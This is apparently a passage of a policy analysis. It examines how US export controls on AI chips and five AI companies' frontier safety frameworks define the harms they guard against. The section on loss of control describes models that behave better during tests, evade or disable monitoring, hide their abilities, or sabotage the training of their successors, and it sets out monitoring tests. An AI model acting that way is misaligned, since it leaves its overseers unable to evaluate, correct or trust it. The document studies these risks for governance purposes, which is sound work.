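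BIS did not estimate how much worse Chinese weapons would be without the chips. The United States and the Soviet Union designed thermonuclear weapons in the 1950s on computers far weaker than a modern phone, so better chips probably help a weapons laboratory work faster or test less but aren't necessary for building a bomb. The agency also did not say what would follow from a stronger Chinese military, such as a war over Taiwan.

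Most AI chips go to cloud companies, internet firms and universities. BIS's biggest assumption is that these civilian buyers are connected with the military through "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defense industry. Americans had generally needed a license for work that contributed to foreign weapons programs only if they knew that it did. BIS argued that military-civil fusion makes this hard to know, so it required Americans to get a license before supporting production of the most advanced chips in China, even if they couldn't determine what the chips were for.

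BIS treated supercomputers similarly, defining one as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision operations per second, or twice as many at lower precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. An exporter needs a license to supply chips for such a machine in China even if its owner will use it to forecast the weather. Exporters would have had the same duties if BIS had left out everything it wrote about nuclear weapons. The stated harm matters more to the officials who review license applications, because BIS based its presumption of denial on the risk that buyers would use the items against American security or foreign policy interests, including human rights.

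BIS revised these controls in October 2023, partly because chip designers had redesigned their products to fall just below its limits. The revisions, which changed how BIS measured chips, consist of a rule on chips, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and a companion rule on manufacturing equipment. In the companion rule, BIS said it was refining the 2022 controls to achieve "national security objectives" more effectively. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a law firm alert, describes the target as China's ability to buy or make high-end chips "critical for military use". BIS had stated a similar military target a year earlier, when its announcement referred to chips "used in military applications", according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022).

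### Denying a military use or keeping a general lead

Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, described a broader purpose for export controls. In a speech on September 16, he said that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced chips. In a speech in April 2023, he described a purpose closer to the rule's. He called the chip controls narrow measures to protect national security and denied that they were a technology blockade.

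An official could sincerely want both to deny China military uses of chips and to keep a general lead over it, but these aims target different harms. The first targets a specific use of chips by the Chinese state, such as designing a warhead. The second targets China catching up in a technology with many uses, which could happen without anyone misusing a chip.

Suppose a hospital chain in Shanghai applies to buy 1,000 advanced chips to read X-rays. An official who wants to prevent military use needs to know whether the hospitals would give the army the chips or time on them. If inspections could rule that out, the official could approve the sale. An official who wants to keep a general lead over China would worry even if the hospitals were honest, because the purchase adds to China's total computing power and may free other chips for its AI companies. This official might refuse the sale,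 or approve it if the revenue helped American chipmakers more than the chips helped China.

The two aims also call for different limits over time. A limit meant to keep chips out of a particular weapon should stay at the performance the weapon needs, however good newer chips become. A policy of staying two generations ahead would let the limit rise as American chips improve. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead would hold the limit where it is or lower it, and would also target the factories and equipment that could let China make its own chips.

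These purposes also require different evidence of success. Even if China's AI companies fell years behind, its army could still get every chip it wanted, because an army may need far fewer chips than a commercial AI company.

People who favor the military reading can reply that military-civil fusion removes most of these differences. If the Chinese army can take any chip in the country, every civilian sale is a possible military sale, and a broad ban makes sense. This is a good argument as long as inspections don't work. Reliable inspections would give a government a reason to relax the ban if it feared only military use, but not if it wanted a lead.

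The 2022 text mostly supports the military reading. BIS mentions China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and objects to China making its own advanced chips, but it cites weapons as the reason for that objection. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the purpose of the controls as a whole more broadly, as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier models, "for military and civilian purposes".

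### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended its chip licensing to the whole world. The new rule put close allies in a favored group, countries under a US arms embargo in a restricted group, and most other countries in between. BIS also controlled the export of some model weights for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

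The background section of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a pathway to harm in more detail than the agency gave in 2022. In this pathway, a developer trains a model on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. The model can then supply protocols and help with troubleshooting, which lets people without expertise design and produce chemical or biological weapons cheaply. BIS also named advanced military and intelligence applications, powerful cyber operations and mass surveillance. It listed several of the same dangers in its press release.

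BIS's concern had broadened since 2022 to "malicious actors" in general, including people who work for no government. But its example begins with a finished model. Limiting chip exports would help only if somebody would otherwise train such a model on the exported chips and the model then reached a person who wanted a weapon. The country where the computers are located matters little to that person, because people can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere.

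The limits on the middle group are easier to explain as a way of keeping a lead. BIS wrote that its licensing policy would let users in some of these countries "develop any AI models short of the frontier" (quoted in The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, interprets the objective as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind. Harithas puts the frontier at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

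The middle group included Switzerland and Poland, which the United States did not seriously suspect of planning a biological attack. BIS could defend limiting chip exports to them as a precaution against smuggling, or against companies renting the chips to Chinese customers. Those risks would justify strict security checks at data centers, but they are a weaker reason to stop a Swiss company with excellent security from training a frontier model.

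Some official statements also suggest that the rule was meant to preserve a U.S. lead in technology. BIS quoted the 2018 export control statute, which says that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science and technology. The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and surveillance, but it also calls for American technology to underpin AI use around the world. That goal requires selling many chips abroad. Supporters also saw the rule as a competitive measure. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls it "essential to winning strategic competition with China".

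The control on model weights fits the chemical weapons example better than the limits on chips do. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, which leaves far fewer steps between the export and the harm. The control covered closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

BIS left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, although someone planning a poisoning could misuse one more easily than a closed model. The choice was defensible because the best open models were then less capable than the best closed ones, and no license requirement can bring back weights that are already public. But a government protecting a lead would likely have made the same choice, because American companies owed much of their advantage to their closed models.

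### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and comparable products from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains the purpose very briefly, citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. It doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance, or describe how a chip in China could hurt anyone.

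The conditions for a license are more informative. The exporter must certify that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders
- chip factories will not divert capacity from American customers
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the shipments to customers in the United States

BIS says the conditions are partly meant to keep the destination country's advanced computing from exceeding that of the United States. The cap of one half sets a numerical limit to protect this general lead, but it would not stop a weapons laboratory, which might need only a small fraction of the permitted chips.

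Other conditions address misuse. The buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must certify that no existing control on the buyer or the use of the chips forbids the sale. BIS therefore kept its older concern about military users but no longer explained what it feared they would do.

BIS also sought a smaller lead than Sullivan did. The new policy lets China buy one H200 for every two sold in the United States, which a government seeking the largest possible lead would be unlikely to allow. It looks more like the older policy Sullivan had rejected, under which the United States sold its competitors good technology and kept the best for itself.

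To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS gives no reason for choosing 21,000. AMD's MI325X, one of the two chips BIS names as examples, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the agency may have set the limit to fit existing products without considering what a dangerous user could do with them.

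Officials defended the policy mainly by citing its benefits to the United States. In a BIS (2026) press release, the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump said they would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

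BIS's reasons for selling chips give little help to an official who has to decide when to refuse. If a Chinese company meets every condition and wants 20,000 chips to train a better chatbot, the official can't tell from BIS's explanation whether a better Chinese chatbot is a harm.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia. In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to this practice. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order had replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence".

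BIS again named specific harms. A company could use the computing power to train and run advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. BIS's examples are more effective conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation".

The license requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters, whether or not the customer has any connection with a military. BIS writes that the restrictions will undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models. That would directly serve a government that wanted a lead in AI, though a government that feared only military use could also defend it by citing military-civil fusion.

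One exemption does depend on the harm. BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, saying they "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese retailer can therefore rent a large number of chips to recommend its products. The exemption also covers social media companies' recommender systems, which decide which posts people see. This seems to conflict with BIS's concern about disinformation, since a propagandist needs to spread false stories as well as write them.

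According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies above a combined TPP of 12,000,000 at one data center or a group of linked ones. At 16 bits per operation, a common setting for training, that is 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, or at most about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year. A training run that used 40% of this capacity, a fairly typical share, would reach about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. That is the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

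A company that stayed just below the limit at one data center would therefore need roughly ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The limit is a serious obstacle to very large training runs, but it would do much less to stop someone from building a small model for biology or hacking, or from running an existing model.

In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule's purpose was to stop people from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. That aim is only as clear as the purpose of those restrictions, and in January BIS had begun to consider direct sales of some of the same chips to China. According to the release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so BIS's licensing officers will have to interpret purposes that other people chose.

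### Why the government may prefer to say little

If BIS proposed to restrict a chip and then collected comments for six months, Chinese companies could stockpile the chip in the meantime. In 2022 the agency put its controls on chip-making equipment into force on the day it announced them, citing an "urgent need" to avoid a procedure that would have required public comment first. Its main controls on chips took effect two weeks later.

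Stockpiling is a strong reason to keep a rule secret before it comes out, but not to be vague about its purpose afterwards, because nobody can use an explanation of that purpose to buy more chips once a ban is in force. BIS also does not always put speed first. It gave companies four months to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule so that they could study it and comment.

The government may also have evidence that it can't publish. If American spies learned which laboratory was using a particular supercomputer, an official who described the laboratory's work in detail might expose them. This risk justifies leaving out facts about a laboratory, but it seldom justifies leaving out the general pathway. BIS described pathways in 2022 and 2025 using public intelligence assessments and an example about chemical and biological weapons that revealed no secrets.

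Diplomacy is a more lasting reason for reticence. The United States needs the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment, to adopt similar controls. Their governments can more easily defend a measure against nuclear weapons than one that keeps American companies ahead. Trade law is another reason, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let members restrict trade to protect their essential security interests but not to stay ahead of a competitor. China filed a WTO complaint about the chip controls in December 2022.

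American officials therefore have an incentive to write about military uses even if they also want a general lead. The military purpose may be sincere without being the only one, which makes Sullivan's 2022 speech useful evidence about the aim. Diplomacy might also help explain why BIS was so brief in January 2026, since dwelling on China's nuclear program would have been awkward in a document that opened the way to selling China better chips.

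### The five rules on the checklist

The October 2023 revisions share a row with the 2022 rule because BIS presented them as refining it. The AI Diffusion Rule has two rows because its example about chemical and biological weapons applies more directly to model weights than to chips. "Capability" means what either the chips or the models trained on them can do. The last column is a judgment based only on the text of the rules, not on speeches or press releases.

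| Rule | Source | Capability | Pathway | Outcome | Severity | Link from proxy to harm | Aim the text supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 2022, with the October 2023 revisions | Yes, the Chinese state | Yes | Partly, and most fully for nuclear weapons | Partly | No | Partly | Mainly denying military use and surveillance |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025: chips | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Both |
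| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025: model weights | Partly | Yes | Yes, for chemical and biological weapons | Partly | No | Partly | Both |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Partly | No | No | Partly, the loss of American leadership | No | Partly, for the volume of sales but not for chip performance | Mainly a general lead |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Both |

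## What AI companies' safety frameworks say about the harm

Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The company describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all address biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that people can't control. They describe these harms quite differently, and only OpenAI gives a general figure for how severe a harm must be to qualify.

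Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. xAI's framework dates from June 2026, and Google DeepMind's and Meta's from April. OpenAI's is a year older, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI handle their legal duties in separate documents, so each has one stated harm that it chose and another set by law. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 60 people would be far less severe than that, but it could meet the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the California law and the EU's Code of Practice.

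### Outcomes, figures and capability levels

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026), experts first agree on a set of catastrophic outcomes. They then write threat scenarios describing how someone could bring about each outcome, and list the abilities a model would need to help. Finally, Meta tests whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor.

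Meta's framework connects its test for high risk to a specific harm. One outcome it lists is that the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the corresponding scenario, a model finds flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find, and does so far more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without advanced AI. Meta would rate a model as high risk if, for example, testing produced working code for an agent that exploits a critical flaw in a popular program.

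The frameworks are much less clear about how large the harm must be. Meta defines catastrophic outcomes as having devastating effects "on humanity", but an example in one of its cyber scenarios is an attacker stealing a single company's most valuable intellectual property. Neither "large-scale casualties" nor "significant financial loss" comes with a figure.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's definition requires far more harm than California's, so a chemical attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic in California but not as severe under OpenAI's definition.

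OpenAI mainly uses the definition to decide which risks to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta applies nearly the same criteria. It has no separate criterion for measurability, but its plausibility criterion partly covers this by requiring a scenario that Meta can simulate. These criteria exclude some serious harms that build up slowly, which Meta says it handles through other processes.

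Persuasion is one risk that OpenAI left out on these grounds. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), citing OpenAI's earlier description of a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Such a model could plausibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the figures alone don't justify the exclusion. OpenAI has since included risk tiers for harmful manipulation in its governance framework, which must follow the EU Code's list of risks.

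Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to address "severe risks" from the most capable models. It is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk if the company took no further precautions. The September 2025 version tied the levels for weapons, hacking and manipulation to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but did not say how many deaths or dollars would be severe. "Expected" normally means that harm is weighted by its likelihood, so a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths would be as bad as 1,000 certain deaths.

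Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the addition but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. If "severe" has no definition, the company also has to judge how much harm counts as severe.

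Anthropic's policy looks most like Google DeepMind's, since it is largely a table of capability thresholds. But it describes some of the attackers and one of the harms in much more detail, and Anthropic promises to specify its threat models in a Risk Report every three to six months. Readers therefore need both the policy and the Risk Report to learn which harms the company is worried about.

xAI (2026) takes its four areas of risk from the EU Code. The company writes that it has developed scenarios covering the causes and potential harms of the most significant risks, and that it reviews "risk tiers" before accepting any risk that remains. Its sections on risk don't set out the scenarios or the tiers. The previous version, xAI (2025), expressly included catastrophic risk as California defines it, and so borrowed a severity threshold from the statute.

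### Biological weapons in the five frameworks

Companies explain the risk of biological weapons more fully than most other risks. They usually worry about one of two attackers: a person with modest training who wants to make a known agent, or a skilled, well-funded team that wants to design a new one. The table shows which attacker each company worries about, how much help from a model (known as uplift) would cross its threshold, how bad the result would be, and what the company would do if the threshold were crossed.

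| Framework | Actor | Uplift that crosses the threshold | Severity | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Filters on dangerous answers, controlled access, searches for weaknesses, and security for the model weights |
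| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | The model replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | As bad as COVID-19, or worse | Similar protections for a wider range of uses, and policy recommendations on early detection |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help toward a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Strong safeguards before release |
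| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or a model connected to laboratory equipment | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a dangerous agent without human help | The same | Further development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 wording | People or groups with low to medium resources | Help in the company's "reference scenarios" | "Severe scale" | Tighter security, and a written case for the model's safety before general release |
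| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill, and well-resourced skilled groups | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario | "Medium-impact" or "high-impact" weapons | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" before release |
| xAI | "Malicious actors" | Any lowering of the barriers to entry is a concern, but no level is given | Serious injury to people, property or national security interests | Refusals, filters and tests of resistance to manipulation |

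Anthropic's threshold for new weapons comes closest to a complete threat model. It describes a team's budget and training, and the work the model would help the team finish, from designing the agent to spreading it. The policy also compares the result with a pandemic that killed millions of people. Someone who doubts that a model has crossed the threshold can at least ask whether such a team could do the work without a specialist.

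The threshold for known weapons is looser. If "catastrophic" means existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, few attacks by a science graduate with a known agent would qualify. For example, a nerve agent released in a subway could kill hundreds of people without destabilizing global systems. Anthropic still treats help with such weapons as a reason for strong safeguards, so it probably means something less severe here than its general definition suggests.

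Meta divides the risk into three outcomes: less skilled groups could obtain known medium-impact weapons, skilled groups could obtain high-impact ones, and skilled groups could develop biological weapons with new capabilities. Meta doesn't say how many people a medium-impact weapon would kill, but it gives figures for one of its safeguards. In its example of acceptable performance, a model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions that includes information useful for biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use a typical range of tricks to get around the safeguards.

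A model could therefore give unsafe answers to one question in five and still meet this part of the standard. That may be reasonable, since one bad answer rarely amounts to a usable weapon, and Meta says it may raise the 80% figure when the risk is greater. But whether 80% is enough depends on how much damage the unsafe answers could do, and readers can't judge that without knowing whether "medium-impact" means ten deaths or ten thousand.

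xAI describes its safeguards better than the harm. xAI applies heightened safeguards when a user's request shows an intent to develop or use such weapons. A careful attacker would hide that intent and ask what look like ordinary laboratory questions. xAI's filters on CBRN topics could catch some of these questions, but the company doesn't say what level of ability would make the filters necessary.

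### Loss of control

Loss of control is harder to describe because nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe this way, whereas companies can base a biological threat model on past weapons programs and outbreaks. Companies writing about loss of control mostly describe the failure of human oversight and say little about how that failure would hurt people.

Meta writes that many of the possible harms can't reasonably be foreseen, so it deliberately treats the failure of two safety measures as the outcomes to prevent. One is losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release, for instance because the model recognizes tests and behaves better during them. The other is losing the ability to monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitoring or learns to evade it. Meta assumes in a footnote that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" if control were lost.

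This approach makes testing possible. For example, Meta can give a model an ordinary task and a hidden second task, and check whether it completes both without the monitors noticing. Its weakness is the assumption in the footnote. An AI system that escaped monitoring might do enormous damage, or it might cause expensive problems that engineers fix in a week, and Meta offers no way to tell which is more likely. Meta also gives a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, as an example of what it would accept, but doesn't explain how that score relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

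Anthropic's policy describes an earlier part of the pathway. The company is concerned about AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. In the near term, it expects the danger to be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with how its successors are trained or with the evidence used to judge their safety. It fears sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, though the policy does not describe that catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, extends the analysis by assessing the risk for specific pathways and treating internal and external use of the models separately.

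OpenAI treats the problem mainly as a risk of AI self-improvement. Very fast research could create new dangers, including threats to human control, before anyone has learned to detect them. OpenAI also lists several more direct warning signs, such as a model hiding its abilities or undermining safeguards, as research topics, but has not yet set thresholds for them.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set a level at which a model is so stealthy and so aware of its situation that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The April 2026 version merged this area with the risks of automated AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. xAI, the most doubtful of the five companies, calls exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It relies on measuring traits such as deception, along with hacking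 skills that an escaping model would probably need.

### Marginal risk and the conduct of competitors

A search engine can also help someone make a weapon, so a company measuring how much help a model adds (its "uplift") has to decide what to compare the model with. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and it doesn't change as AI improves. For new biological weapons, Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, a hypothetical world with nothing better than the AI models of 2023.

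Meta uses two baselines. Its framework includes an outcome only if people can't currently achieve it without general-purpose AI. But in Meta's definition of an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who don't, the second group can use "existing AI models", so that baseline rises whenever another company releases a good model.

Suppose 5% of beginners can complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI, 30% can do it with a model already on the market, and 33% can do it with a company's new model. The new model adds 28 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 3 compared with the older model. A company that looked only at the second figure might conclude that its model hardly matters.

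Some companies also let their competitors' conduct affect the safeguards they require of themselves. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

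Anthropic has the most elaborate rules. It separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following unilaterally because, if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report. It must also explain there how the comparison affected the decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

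Anthropic also promises to be stricter in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, delaying development if necessary.

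These clauses change how much harm a company will risk, but not how it defines that harm. OpenAI, for example, still counts thousands of deaths as severe harm whatever its competitors do. A reader can't tell from the framework alone whether a company would release a particular model, because that also depends on other companies' safeguards, some of which may be secret.

Marginal reasoning, in which a company counts only the risk its own model adds, can understate the risk when several companies use it. Suppose two companies release equally helpful models with no safeguards, and the yearly chance of a biological attack rises from 1% to 3%. If either company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other one and the chance would stay close to 3%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk, even though the two models together have tripled it.

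The calculation correctly measures what each company could achieve by withdrawing alone, but it is a poor guide to what the companies should agree on or what a government should require of both. Anthropic partly addresses this in its separate list for the industry, where it asks every developer for a strong case that its models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. Readers would then at least see the 3% as well as the small difference one company makes.

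### Why companies prefer general wording

The companies defend general wording mainly by arguing that the science changes quickly. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that listing specific controls for future models proved "overly rigid". xAI says people may use its models in too many ways for it to anticipate them all. Meta concedes that it can't have thought of every threat scenario.

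These are good reasons to be flexible about tests and safeguards, but they don't explain why a company leaves severity vague, since a new model doesn't change how many deaths make an attack catastrophic. Meta makes a similar point, saying it organizes its framework around outcomes because they are "more stable and enduring" than the abilities of any one model. If outcomes are stable, Meta could attach figures to them and rarely need to revise those figures.

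The other argument is for secrecy, because a document that explained exactly where amateur weapon-makers get stuck, and what would get them past it, would help them build weapons. Meta leaves out the detailed steps of its threat scenarios, and some of the abilities they require, while it works out how to balance openness with security. For similar reasons, Anthropic (2026) described its planned security measures only at a high level in October 2024 to avoid weakening its defenses.

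But an attacker would gain nothing from learning whether "medium-impact" means 100 deaths or 10,000. Companies can also disclose that they have withheld details. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and to try to give a brief reason. In some cases it must also show outside reviewers a version with almost nothing removed.

Companies may also have a legal motive for using general words like "significant", though they don't mention it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish for catastrophic risk, and a precise promise is easier to enforce than a general one. This doesn't show that any of the five companies chose its wording for that reason.

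### The five frameworks on the checklist

For these frameworks, the proxy is the test result or level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's row uses the wording of its September 2025 capability levels. The ratings cover only the frameworks, so Anthropic gets no credit for what it explains in its Risk Reports. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades such frameworks in much more detail, using 65 weighted criteria.

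| Framework | Source | Capability | Pathway | Outcome | Severity | Link from proxy to harm | Can competitors' conduct change what the company requires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, by comparison with COVID-19 | Partly | Yes, in both directions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, under stated conditions |
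| Google DeepMind, September 2025 wording | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Possibly, according to its February 2025 version |
| Meta, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly, with some steps withheld | Yes | No | Yes for cyberattacks and biological weapons, partly for loss of control | Indirectly, if uplift studies use other companies' models as the baseline |
| xAI, June 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Not stated |

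## Studies that count and score stated risks

The checklist ratings in the last three sections are one reader's judgments of about 20 texts. Other researchers have done broader studies, either by counting how many documents mention each risk or by grading documents against a long list of criteria. None of these studies measured quite the same thing as the checklist, which rates how much of a threat model a text contains.

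### Counting risks in federal documents

The largest count comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which works with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET runs AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. The researchers had a language model rate more than 1,000 of these documents against a list of 24 risks, from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

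Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, analyzed the ratings of 684 US federal documents. The last major step in each document's history, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. For each risk, a document gets one of three scores:

- 1 if it doesn't mention the risk
- 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, and describes no specific measures against it
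- 3 if it sets out comprehensive measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more

A document counts as covering a risk only if it deals with the risk itself. For example, a document that creates an oversight board doesn't count as covering "governance failure" unless it describes how such a board might fail.

The documents mention 23 of the 24 risks. (None mentions the welfare or rights of AI systems.) For every one of the 23, fewer than half of the documents that mention the risk get the top score. Three risks from the paper's appendix show how much the pattern varies:

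| Risk | No mention | Brief mention | Detailed treatment | Detailed treatment as a share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | 352 | 259 | 73 | 22% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 646 | 21 | 17 | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 646 | 28 | 10 | 26% |

Nearly half of the documents mention security weaknesses, but most do so in passing. Few mention toxic content, but those that do go into detail more often than for any other risk. That may be because a bill about, say, abusive AI-generated images covers little else. AI pursuing its own goals, which is close to the "loss of control" in the state frontier laws, is just as rare and gets less detail. Environmental harm also appears in 38 documents, but only two discuss it in detail.

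The figures for weapons and cyberattacks are uncertain because the appendix seems to have mixed them up with those for fraud, printing the description of each risk beside the name of the other. Either 112 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks and 48 of those go into detail, or 160 mention them and 62 go into detail. In both cases, about two in five of the documents that mention these risks go into detail.

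Hung and colleagues suggest that drafters may write so briefly because they want to leave regulators room to adapt, or because they are acknowledging risks for show without turning them into enforceable terms. The researchers accept that a document's length and detail can't show which explanation is right.

### What the counts measure

To get the top score, a document must describe in detail what people have to do about a risk, but it doesn't have to describe the harm in detail. The invented rule from the first section, which makes developers file a safety plan to prevent mass casualties from biological weapons, would probably score 2. Adding two pages on what the plan must contain and who reviews it would probably raise the score to 3, although readers would know no more about who might build the weapon or how AI would help. A bill that explained the whole pathway to harm but only called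 for a study might still score 2.

The finding is therefore mostly about duties. It suggests that federal drafters often name a risk without prescribing much to deal with it, but it doesn't show how many stated a threat model. Mentions are even weaker evidence of a threat model, since the word "cyberattacks" in a list of concerns counts as a mention.

The choice of documents also affects the results. AGORA contains bills that never passed as well as enacted laws, and Hung and colleagues gave every document equal weight. One enacted document is a single section of a law on flood forecasting. It concerns a hydrology research fellowship program and mentions AI as a possible research priority. Nobody would expect this section to explain the dangers of AI, but it counts as much as a major executive order.

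AGORA also leaves out most laws that apply to AI without being about it. In a separate survey of 272 experts, the typical respondent rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks. Hung and colleagues grouped the risks into seven broad domains and found that, for each domain, fewer than 30% of the documents covering it mentioned finance. This could be a serious gap, or it could reflect the large body of banking law that AGORA doesn't contain. A brief statement can be enough when another law has already defined the harm, as civil rights law had for Colorado's AI Act.

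The larger MIT collection has the same limits, and most of its documents come from the United States, so it is a poor guide to how fully European or Chinese drafters describe harm.

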